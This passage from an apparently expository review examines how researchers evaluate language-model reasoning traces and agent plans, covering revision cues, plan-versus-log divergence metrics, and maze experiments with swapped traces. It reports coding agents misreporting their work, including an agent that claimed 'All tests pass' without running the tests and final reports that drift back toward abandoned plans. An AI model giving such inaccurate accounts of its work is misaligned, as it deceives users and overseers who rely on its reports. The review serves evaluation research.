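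To rule out this explanation, the evaluator can resample from just before "wait", so that all the continuations share the same bad start, and compare those that change course with those that persist. She should also allow plenty of tokens for each continuation to finish. The mathematics prompt in this study limited the response to 750 tokens, so a late change of approach could have failed because too few were left.

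d'Aliberti and Ribeiro describe shifts as symptoms of unstable inference. Their evidence fits that description, but it fits the invented example just as well, where the shift is a symptom of trouble and also a partial remedy.

### Telling the model to reconsider

They also had the models answer each problem twice, the second time with an added cue, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." With the cue, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics rose by about 8 percentage points. The gains were much smaller on crosswords (0.45 points) and Rush Hour (0.01). The table shows the results for the 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers as counts per 1,000 pairs.

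| | Right after the cue | Wrong after the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 249 | 73 | 322 |
| Wrong before | 158 | 520 | 678 |
| Total | 407 | 593 | 1,000 |

The net gain of 85 correct answers consists of 158 corrections and 73 new errors. The correction rate, R, is the share of wrong answers that became right, here 158 / 678, or about 23 per cent. The degradation rate, D, is the share of right answers that became wrong, and 73 / 322 is also about 23 per cent. If I is the initial accuracy, then

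final accuracy = I + (1 − I)R − I × D

When the rates are equal, the result depends on how many answers were initially wrong. If the model had started with 70 per cent of its answers right, the cue would have lowered accuracy by about 9 points at the same rates.

The improvement is still real. A second, independent attempt by an equally capable model would gain and lose about the same number of correct answers, but here the gains were more than twice the losses. However, the researchers compared different wordings of the cue only with each other, not with a neutral sentence. The benefit may therefore come from prompting any new attempt rather than from asking the model to reconsider.

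The abstract claims that triggered shifts reliably improve accuracy when the model is uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which for each token is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. For the fifth of mathematics responses with the highest average entropy, the cue raised accuracy by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 for the rest. Uncertain answers are wrong more often, however, so they also leave more to correct. When the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, entropy made no detectable difference for either Qwen model, and for Llama 3.1-8B higher entropy went with slightly worse results. A smaller test on the final copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B did find a strong effect with the same kind of controls. The cue also lowered Llama's accuracy by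 4.2 points overall, so "reliably" is too strong.

### Revisions within one trace

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined revisions that models make without such a cue. It tested 11 models on 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. A rebus is a picture riddle in which the arrangement of words and images encodes a phrase. In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E, which reads as "M, A in E", or Maine.

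Their annotators, mostly language models, divided each trace into steps and recorded the candidate answers, the evidence used and how well the two fit together. A substantive revision must change at least one of these from an earlier position, in response to an identifiable trigger and with support from the puzzle. In the Maine example, the model first tries "man-in-the-moon", then writes "No, let us sound it out carefully" and arrives at Maine, which counts as a substantive revision. A later "Let us reconsider" doesn't count because the model only repeats its answer.

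These criteria work clearly better than searching for reflective phrases. In 110 traces with 62 human-confirmed effective revisions, the phrase search flagged 85 passages and found 48 of the revisions, while the full criteria flagged 60 passages and found 49.

The researchers compared the first clearly preferred answer in each trace with the final answer. The table shows some of their results alongside those for the triggered second attempts.

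| Model | Revision | Right before | Correction rate | Degradation rate | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Triggered | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Triggered | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | +6.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Triggered | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | −4.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Within the trace | 50.0% | 22.8% | 5.9% | +8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Within the trace | 52.5% | 11.8% | 5.3% | +2.8 |
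| MiniMax M3 | Within the trace | 10.5% | 3.9% | 11.1% | +2.3 |

The net change in correct answers can be misleading. MiniMax M3 lost 3 of its 27 correct answers (11%) and corrected 9 of its 230 wrong ones (4%). It was far more likely to lose a correct answer than to fix a wrong one, but it still had a net gain because it had so few correct answers to lose. Qwen 3.8 Max had the same net gain as Qwen2.5-1.5B but spoiled far fewer correct answers.

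All 11 models' final answers were right more often than the answers they first preferred, though the gain was clearly larger than chance would produce for only four models. This is compatible with the low accuracy of shifted traces in the earlier study, because revisions can improve on the answers they replace and still leave those traces less accurate than traces that never needed revising.

The rates cover only traces in which the researchers could identify both an early preference and a final answer, and these are not typical. GPT-5.5 had 74 such traces out of 400, and Doubao 2.1 Pro had 132. Doubao's final accuracy was 86.4 per cent on those traces, compared with 41.2 per cent on the full set.

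### Models whose full traces are hidden

Guo and colleagues avoided hidden traces in some of the proprietary models by switching reasoning off. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with no reasoning effort, and Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 ran with thinking disabled. The researchers prompted the models to write their complete step-by-step reasoning in a response field called "visible_cot", and analysed that text. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran with minimal effort, and the records do not confirm that its hidden reasoning was fully off.

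This is better than analysing a provider's summary, because the evaluator sees everything the model wrote. But the text is an explanation written on request and may differ a great deal from the trace the same model writes in its reasoning mode. The lengths suggest that it does, since GPT-5.6 Sol's text averaged 105 characters per puzzle, about one sentence, while Kimi K3's averaged more than 19,000. The number of revisions per trace therefore can't be compared across these models, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol are very weak evidence of how it revises when it reasons at length.

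### Noticing a conflict without resolving it

A model's trace may contain a statement that its current answer conflicts with the evidence, but no effective revision afterwards. For Qwen 3.7 Plus, 77.8 per cent of traces contained such a statement, and an effective revision followed in 47.6 per cent of those. Across the 11 models, between 32.7 and 66.9 per cent of traces with a stated conflict had no effective revision afterwards.

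Those figures include cases where the model tried something else and failed. The share of traces in which the model kept its earlier candidate and made no effective revision, 11 to 33 per cent, is a better measure of ignoring the conflict. Models also found better interpretations and then dropped them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

Guo and colleagues stopped two Qwen models at the first stated conflict to see whether the earlier reasoning was holding them back. Each model then continued with either its full trace or only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. The table covers cases where the candidate at that point was wrong.

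| Model | Kept the wrong candidate, with trace → without | Reached the right answer, with trace → without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 56.7% → 25.0% | 10.0% → 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 47.7% → 9.1% | 11.4% → 15.9% |

Removing the trace made the models change their answers much more often, but the increase in right answers was small enough to be due to chance. It also seemed to make them abandon some correct candidates. When the candidate was correct, errors rose from 1 to 4 out of 22 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 4 to 9 out of 31 for Qwen 3.8 Max. The earlier text evidently made the models more likely to keep their candidates, whether right or wrong. A model that changes its answer more readily is therefore not necessarily better at revising.

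### Changing the task midway

The evaluator can also choose when to make a revision necessary. Wu and colleagues gave models mathematics problems with an altered condition, such as a wrong value for a variable. They interrupted the trace after 10 to 90 per cent of its normal length, supplied the correction and let the model continue. For programming problems, they changed the starting code or added constraints. Accuracy dropped by up to 60 per cent when these updates came late.

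When the models were interrupted at 30 per cent, roughly four fifths of the errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, where the model fails to check the new information and take it into account. Adding a short instruction solved this problem on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. So the models could revise their work on the easier problems once they accepted the update, but they may also have had trouble replanning on the harder ones.

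The final answer alone can't show whether a model revised its plan. A model may accept an update, choose a suitable new sub-goal and then make an arithmetic error. It may also solve the problem from scratch and get the right answer without repairing its plan.

Countdown allows a more direct test. The evaluator stops the model after "make 8 from 25, 30 and 3" and adds that the 3 is a misprint for 2. No combination of 25, 30 and 2 gives 8, but the model can still reach 32 with (30 − 2) ÷ 4 = 7 and 7 + 25 = 32. To repair its plan, it has to give up the 8 and stop saving the 4 for the last multiplication. Before looking at the final answer, the evaluator records whether the model drops the old sub-goal, whether it states a reachable one, and whether its next operations work toward that new sub-goal.

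A control shows whether the model is responding to the update's content or only to the interruption. In the control, the evaluator says that 25 and 30 are misprints for 26 and 31. The sub-goal of making 8 is still reachable, since 31 − 26 + 3 = 8, so the model should keep it and change only the arithmetic. A model that abandons the sub-goal in both versions is probably reacting to the interruption. If it keeps the sub-goal in the control but replaces it when the 3 becomes a 2, its revision depends on whether the sub-goal is still reachable.

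## Comparing an agent's stated plan with what it does

In Countdown, the model writes both the sub-goal and the arithmetic that follows it, so an evaluator can only compare one part of the model's text with another. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a command line. The scaffold, the program that passes the model's requests to the tools, logs every call, so the evaluator can compare the agent's stated plan with a more reliable record than its own text. The model chooses the calls, but writing that it ran the tests doesn't add a test run to the log.

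*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records of each coding session: the plan the agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report to the user. In one report, the agent claimed "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

### From a plan and a log to a score

The evaluator first extracts the plan. If the scaffold has a task-list tool, she can copy the items from it. Otherwise, a judge model finds announcements in the agent's prose, such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler", and lists the intended actions in order. She then sorts the planned and logged actions into the same set of types, because she can't compare a sentence with a command directly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use six types: READ (inspecting or searching files), WRITE (creating or editing files), EXECUTE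 (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something from the internet), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists and sub-agents) and OTHER.

To align the two sequences, she finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of actions that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / number of planned steps

Suppose an agent plans to read the config, edit the handler, run the tests and fetch the live page to check it. The plan is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK, and the log is READ, EXECUTE, WRITE, EXECUTE. The longest common subsequence is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The extra EXECUTE before the edit doesn't increase divergence, because only planned steps that are missing or out of order count towards it.

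### Scoring after a revision

Agents often change their plans for good reasons. Suppose the agent reads the config and discovers that a program generates the handler from a template. It announces a new plan to edit the template, run the generator and run the tests, and then follows it. A comparison with the original plan would still count this as a failure because the agent never fetched the live page.

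The evaluator should therefore divide the log at each revision of the plan and compare each part only with the plan in force at the time. It should not score steps the agent had not reached when it replaced the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses this approach in its judge instructions. The judge copies out the initial plan, notes every deviation up to the first new plan, and does the same for each later plan. Within each part, an omitted step counts against the agent even if the final result is no worse.

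Under this rule, an agent that rewrites its plan before every action will always appear to follow the plan. An agent may also depart from its plan first and announce the change afterwards, which would be post-hoc narration. The evaluator should therefore apply each revision only to the actions that come after it, and record the number of revisions and what prompted each one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich pooled all the planned steps of a session instead of scoring against the latest revision of the plan, so a step that the agent sensibly replaced can still count as divergence. Pooling also mixes task lists, which usually come early and follow the user's request, with prose plans, which come later and cover the next few steps in the code. In the 535 sessions that had both, the F1 score for agreement between them was only 0.275.

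### Plans, actions and reports in real coding sessions

Their data consist of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They could measure divergence in the 2,646 sessions that had both a log and an extractable plan. Divergence averaged 0.357, and the agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their plans. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95 per cent interval 0.74 to 1.35). This fits Suchman's view of plans as resources for action, although the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

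They also asked whether the final report resembles the plan more than the log, which they call narrative repair:

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / number of steps in the report

Suppose the agent in the first example reports that it updated the handler and checked the live page, which gives WRITE, NETWORK. Both steps are in the plan, but only WRITE is in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A report that gives EXECUTE, WRITE, EXECUTE would score (2 − 3)/3 = −0.33, because it is closer to the log than to the plan.

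Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, and 38.7 per cent of reports had a positive score. But the score rose by 0.771 as divergence increased from 0 to 1, or by 0.731 after controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports drift back towards those plans.

Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any sequence the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log, and repair cannot be positive. More generally,

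repair ≤ divergence × (planned steps / steps in the report)

so the highest possible repair score rises with divergence whatever the agent writes.

Short logs can also inflate both divergence and repair. A log of three actions can match at most half of a six-step plan, so divergence is at least 0.5. It also leaves little for the report to match, which tends to raise repair. The usual linear control for length would not fully remove this effect, because an extra action matters much more in a short log than in a long one. An evaluator could test how much of the relationship is real by swapping reports between sessions with plans and logs of similar length. If repair rises with divergence by the same amount after the swap, the rise does not come from how agents describe their own work.

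### Limits of the action types and the judges

Because there are so few action types, a long log matches almost any plan. The median session had 59 actions and six planned steps. If each action were drawn at random from four equally likely types, a 59-action log would contain any given six-step plan in order more than 99 per cent of the time. A plan to edit the handler also counts as fulfilled if the agent edits an unrelated file. A low divergence is therefore weak evidence that an agent did what it said.

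The abandonment rate is also hard to interpret because the paper defines it as the share of planned action types that the agent never executed, but describes the result as a share of planned steps. The two can differ widely. An agent that plans five edits and makes only one has abandoned four of its five steps but none of its action types. If it plans nine reads and one download and skips only the download, it has abandoned a tenth of its steps but half of its action types.

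Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their plan extraction on 50 passages. The judge extracted 171 planned steps, of which 33 were not in the text, giving a precision of 0.807. It missed nothing in 41 of the 50 passages (0.820). They combined the two figures into an F1 score of 0.814, above the threshold of 0.75 they had set in advance. The score is a little unusual because it combines a share of steps with a share of passages. It also doesn't cover the keyword rules that assign each planned step to a type. Still, the extraction is good enough for comparing large groups of sessions, but it is risky for a single session because about one in five extracted steps is not in the text, and such a step may look like one the agent abandoned.

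Another judge, which decided whether the log supports a claim in the report, failed its test. On 99 claims it agreed with a human coder 55.6 per cent of the time. It accepted 67 per cent of the claims and the human 36 per cent, so they would have agreed on 45.5 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most of the errors favoured the agent, with 37 claims that only the judge accepted and 7 that only the human accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusions from its estimate that 35.3 per cent of claims lacked support.

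### Plans supplied by the scaffold

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing bugs in real software, with four language models. SWE-agent supplies the plan, so they could vary it. The standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. In the other settings, they removed the plan, left out reproduction or validation, added checks with existing tests or a final summary, moved reproduction after the patch, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

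Their compliance score combines three measures:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that first occur in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for a combined score of 0.63. Skipped phases count twice because they lower both coverage and order.

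Here the evaluator doesn't need to extract the plan, and commands are easier to classify than prose. Two human annotators and the automatic labels agreed almost perfectly on 320 actions (a kappa of 0.99). But the sample contained only the first action of each planned phase, so it left out actions that belong to no phase, which may be harder to classify.

Even without a plan, the agents largely followed the standard workflow. In most runs, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still navigated, reproduced, patched and validated in that order. Agents that comply closely with the standard plan may therefore be following habits learned in training.

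Incomplete plans provide better evidence that a plan's text affects what the agent does. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan omitted the reproduction phase than when they had no plan, so the incomplete plan seems to have suppressed part of their usual workflow. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan hurts task success more than having no plan.

That conclusion doesn't hold equally for every model. GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan omitted validation, but DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped the most, but many of its runs failed because it wrote malformed tool calls, including 349 in the setting without reproduction. These failures are weak evidence of whether it would have followed the plan.

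Ignoring the plan can also be sensible. When the plan called for patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small usually reproduced it first anyway. It solved 28 problems without a plan that it had not solved with the standard plan, and 16 of these remained after the researchers excluded problems with unstable results. In such cases, a common pattern for all four models was that the agent given the plan had followed it, written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, and then repeatedly tried to satisfy that test.

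### Plans declared by the agent

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then gave each plan back to the model that wrote it. The model worked in a ReAct loop, which alternates reasoning with single actions and doesn't enforce the plan. A rule-based program checked whether all the steps it could score appeared in the log in the declared order. It allowed extra actions and counted attempted actions even if they failed.

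According to the abstract, the agents preserved the plan in 22 to 45 per cent of runs on three of the four benchmarks, but the detailed results include a lower rate of 12.1 per cent for Gemma-4-26B on software repair. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the rates range from 42.2 to 67.9 per cent in the detailed results but from 65.6 to 69.1 per cent in the text.

Agents carried out longer plans in full less often, but that is expected when a plan counts only if every step is carried out. An agent that carries out each step with a probability of 80 per cent completes 33 per cent of five-step plans and 11 per cent of ten-step plans. On the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web, the drop between plans of four or five steps and plans of six or seven is about what a constant rate per step predicts. On ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, the drop is much steeper for two of the three models, so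 those agents probably do lose track of longer plans.

Individual verdicts are also unreliable. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was low (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators agreed with each other about as little (0.35). Oota and colleagues take this as evidence that the program is about as good as a person. The low agreement between annotators also suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what preserving a plan means.

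The researchers then built executors, programs that run each plan according to its type. A predefined plan stays fixed. A sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into sub-goals, and a search tries several plans and selects the best result. The table gives the range across the three models on ALFWorld. Adherence is the share of planned steps that the agent completed within its budget.

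| Type of plan | Adherence | Whole plan completed | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 0.86–0.93 | 54.0–72.9% | 51.5–55.6% |
| Sequential | 1.00 | 100% | 55.0–66.2% |
| Hierarchical | 0.79–0.85 | 30.3–41.3% | 60.0–84.0% |
| Search | 1.00 | 98.5–100% | 49.5–91.8% |

Hierarchical plans had the lowest adherence, but each model solved more tasks with them than with sequential plans, which had perfect adherence. The difference in adherence is partly due to length, since hierarchical plans had 10 to 13 steps and sequential plans had about four. The perfect score for sequential plans may also reflect the loophole in scoring revised plans, because an agent that can replace its remaining steps is unlikely to leave any undone.

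### What adherence and departure leave open

An agent's actions can match a plan that had no influence on them, if the agent would have acted the same way without it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) measured how often this happens in tasks where an agent can look up two useful pieces of information, A and B, in either order. In retail customer service, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9 per cent of runs with a plan that put A first, and in 84.9 per cent of runs without a plan.

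The plan may also come too late to influence the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world like the one in which Arghal and colleagues tried to decode an agent's route. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the model committed to a move in the text, and its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. When a plan is written that late, a matching move is weak evidence that the plan caused it.

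In a routed executor, the agent's actions also match its plan because the program issues the steps in order. The plan controls the actions through the program, so the match doesn't show that the model would use the plan to choose its own steps.

Departure from the stated plan is just as ambiguous. The agent may have learned something that made the plan obsolete, or run out of budget while still following it. It may also fail to act on information it can report correctly. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their agent walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An all-or-nothing score would also count a run as a failure if the agent skipped one step, even if the plan guided most of the run.

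### Changing the plan

Li and colleagues therefore compared two opposing plans as well as removing the plan. When the plan put B first, Luna looked up A first in only 0.3 per cent of retail runs. The effect of switching the plan divides into two parts:

90.6 points (A plan against B plan) = 6.0 points (A plan against no plan) + 84.6 points (no plan against B plan)

Across three kinds of task and two models, switching the plan changed the share of runs that looked up A by 67 to 99 percentage points, while deleting the A-first plan changed it by only 6 to 24. An evaluator who only deleted the plan could therefore see a change of just 6 points and might conclude that the agent ignores its plan.

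The effect of deletion also depends on details unrelated to planning. In another experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the order of the customer's records. Without a plan, Luna had chosen A in 96.7 per cent of retail runs, but after the reversal it never did, because it tended to take the first record. The effect of deleting the A-first plan therefore rose from 3.3 to 100 points, while the effect of switching plans was 100 points in both orders.

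This is strong evidence that a plan can direct an agent's next choice, though not that the agent plans several steps ahead. The plan named the information to look up first, so the agent only had to follow an instruction, and a single sentence stating the priority had almost as strong an effect as a full plan in most cases. Li and colleagues also supplied the plans themselves. An agent might give more weight to an instruction from outside than to a sub-goal it wrote a few steps earlier. (Switching plans made little difference to success on the retail and airline tasks, as one would expect when either order is acceptable.)

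Some evidence suggests that text the model wrote itself can also direct its actions. Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision into another, then forced the agent to choose a move immediately. The move followed the transplanted text. Editing the agent's activations gave them much less control. But the transplanted text may contain a preference for a particular move as well as a plan, and the agent had no chance to reconsider before moving.

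To test a plan the agent wrote, the evaluator can use a bug that could be fixed in two places. Suppose a test fails because an exporter writes dates in a new format that a parser can't read. The agent could make the parser accept the new format or make the exporter write the old one. The evaluator resamples the plan until she has examples proposing each fix, because Macar and colleagues found that handwritten replacements understate the influence of a model's own text. She then removes any file names from the plans, so that the agent can't copy its next action from them, and inserts each plan at the same point in the same session.

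If the agent opens the parser's files when the plan is to fix the parser, and the exporter's files when the plan is to fix the exporter, the stated sub-goal is guiding its choice. If it opens the parser's files under both plans, the plan probably has little influence on that choice, even though comparing the plan with the log would show perfect adherence whenever the agent announced the parser fix. Runs without a plan show which fix the agent prefers by default, and the plan for the other fix is more informative to test.

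## Testing whether performance depends on what the sub-goals say

An evaluator who swaps one plan for another learns about a single decision. To test whether a model solves more problems because of the content of its sub-goals, she can control the text the model learns from, force it to work from written sub-goals, or choose tasks that should be impossible without them.

### Training on examples of the behaviours

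Gandhi and colleagues began by comparing two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each trained with 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only 30. Qwen had used all four labelled behaviours more often from the beginning, and it verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose. Llama did little of either throughout.

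The fine-tuning on example traces described earlier tested whether these behaviours caused the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote five sets of 1,000 training examples. One set contained all four behaviours, one contained only backtracking, and the other three each combined backtracking with one other behaviour. After this fine-tuning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong.

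Stated sub-goals were not essential. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened sub-goal setting and backward chaining. Sub-goal setting survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Sub-goals may have been inessential because trial and error works well in Countdown. Half of the puzzles apparently had just three starting numbers, which leaves 48 paths, compared with 1,152 for four numbers, and 48 is few enough to try one by one. The experiment can't show what sub-goals contribute by themselves, because every set of examples included backtracking.

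Training can also stop a model from describing a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. A count of stated verifications would fall even though the model was still rejecting wrong results.

Wrong solutions worked as examples, but their content may still have mattered. A trace can state a sub-goal that suits the puzzle, such as making 8, and then reach a wrong answer through an arithmetic error. A stricter test would give the model traces unrelated to the problem.

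### Traces from a different maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran such a test with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the square with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns as if there were no walls. A square five steps from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, has f = 5 + 7 = 12. The trace records every square that A* puts on its list of candidates and every square it continues from, with the values of g and h. A program can therefore check each line.

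The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from solutions alone, and another learned from correct traces followed by solutions. For a third, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with its correct solution but another maze's trace.

On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on solutions alone succeeded 10.0 per cent of the time. The model trained with correct traces succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time, and the model trained with swapped traces 83.3 per cent, although the latter never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. In a second type of maze, with open caves instead of corridors, the success rate was 89.1 per cent with swapped traces and 56.2 per cent with correct ones. The advantage on cave mazes persisted when the researchers changed the random starting weights or reshuffled the traces.

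Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the traces more accurate either. The model trained on correct traces of cave mazes improved its solution rate from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. In the corridor mazes, that share stayed at about 97 or 98 per cent.

An irrelevant trace might help by giving the model more computation, regardless of what the trace says. Consistency also seems to matter, since models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. But Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a model on placeholder tokens, so the results don't show whether the extra length was enough or whether the model needed text in the form of a search.

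There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to stated sub-goals. First, A* traces don't include sub-goals such as reaching a gap in the wall, because the algorithm picks its next square by comparing numbers. Second, the experiment shows that a model can learn to do without a meaningful trace, but not that a model with meaningful traces ignores them. The model trained on correct traces may well have been using them, since when it solved a corridor maze, its trace was valid 97.7 per cent of the time, even though a single mistake made the trace invalid.

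But the model had not learned A* as a general method. On 100 grids with start and goal in open space, where A* needs very little search, it found a correct path in only five. In about 8 per cent of its responses across all the test mazes, the trace followed the rules of A* but the final path differed from the one the trace had found.

### The case against reading traces as thinking

In *Position*, a paper from the same research group, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat these tokens as a record of thinking. They reason that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the answer, so it does not train the model to write a trace that means what it appears to say. The trace would look like human reasoning anyway, because the model has learned from so much human writing. "Aha" may just be a phrase that tends to appear at that point in a worked solution.

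In the maze experiments, the traces still helped after their meaning was destroyed, so the benefit there did not depend on the meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues add question-answering results in which pretrained models fine-tuned on incorrect traces did better than those fine-tuned on correct ones. They also cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training smaller models, although human readers rated them the least interpretable.

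Their alternative is to treat the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

and training teaches the model to produce it. A need not make sense to a human reader. If some of it does, that may be an accident of the training data, and further reinforcement learning could remove it. The paper also points to a practical danger. In a study with people who could not check the answers themselves, seeing the trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

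This is a strong argument against trusting a sub-goal just because it reads well, but a weaker one against testing it. Kambhampati and colleagues do not claim that traces never have an interpretable meaning. They exempt tool calls, which must mean something outside the model, and research on how the tokens help the model itself, such as the resampling work of Bogdan and colleagues. An evaluator who changes "make 8" to "make 35" and watches the next operation is doing this second kind of research.

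Their inequality also holds for text that helps because of its meaning. It doesn't show how often that happens, and the frequency may differ between a model trained only on mazes and one trained on a large part of the internet. The maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and nothing in their training could have taught them that people who announce a target then work towards it. A pretrained model has seen that pattern many times, so the words "make 8" could influence its arithmetic even if reinforcement learning never rewarded the connection. Kambhampati and colleagues might call this imitating a routine, but it would still count as planning if changing the stated target changed the steps.

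### Whether the maze results carry over

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 corridor mazes, with the A* traces written out in English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by these models and by those trained from scratch on 500,000 corridor mazes. The first row is for the type of maze used in training, and the other rows are for mazes generated by different algorithms.

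| Test mazes | From scratch: solutions only | From scratch: correct traces | From scratch: swapped traces | Qwen3-8B: solutions only | Qwen3-8B: correct traces | Qwen3-8B: swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors (Wilson) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Corridors (Kruskal) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Corridors (depth-first) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
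| Caves (random walk) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Caves (random walls) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

The researchers consider the two halves largely consistent because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved Qwen3-8B, which had solved only 1.3 per cent of the first type beforehand. But fine-tuning on solutions alone improved it just as much. The pretrained model therefore did not show the large benefit from irrelevant traces that made the original result surprising.

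The depth-first row is the most informative because the model trained on solutions alone still had room to improve there. Correct traces added 21.1 points, while swapped traces subtracted 1.6. Correct traces also beat swapped ones in every other row. This suggests that the meaning of the trace matters more in a pretrained model than in one trained from scratch. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from a single model on one kind of task, and both kinds of trace lowered performance on the random-walk caves.

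This experiment would be straightforward to run with real sub-goals in Countdown. The researcher fine-tunes copies of a pretrained model on three sets of traces with identical, correct arithmetic. In the first set, the sub-goal fits the arithmetic ("make 8", then 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 + 3 = 8). In the second, the sub-goal comes from a different puzzle ("make 14", followed by the same two lines). In the third, filler of the same length replaces the sub-goal. If the model trained on the first set solves no more new puzzles than the other two, the model does not need a fitting sub-goal to learn the task. If it solves more, the researcher can change its sub-goals at test time to see whether it also uses them.

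### Handing each sub-goal to an executor

*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) describes a system built to use sub-goals. A planner writes a short description of the next step, which names the kind of reasoning and the sub-goal. An executor then does the detailed work with that description as input. A third model summarises the result for the planner, which writes the next description, so the plan can change as the work proceeds. The executor is an ordinary language model, and the planner is the same model with a small set of added weights.

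The planner's training compares sub-goals by what they lead to. For each of two candidate steps, the researchers estimate g, the chance that the system will eventually reach the correct answer after taking it. They use the pair for training only if

ln g(better step) − ln g(worse step) > 0.4

If one sub-goal leads to success 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, their log success rates differ by ln 1.5 = 0.405, just enough to count. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers gives no separate signal like this for a sub-goal.

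Across tests in mathematics, science and logic, the system scored about 6 percentage points higher than the best alternative with each of three base models. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for example, it averaged 54.2 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent for reinforcement learning on the same data.

The ablations give more information about the role of the written sub-goals. Xiong and colleagues tested the fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter system on two sets of mathematics problems, switching off one level at a time.

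| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor | 86.1% | 31.2% | 58.7% |
| Executor alone | 84.2% | 27.1% | 55.7% |
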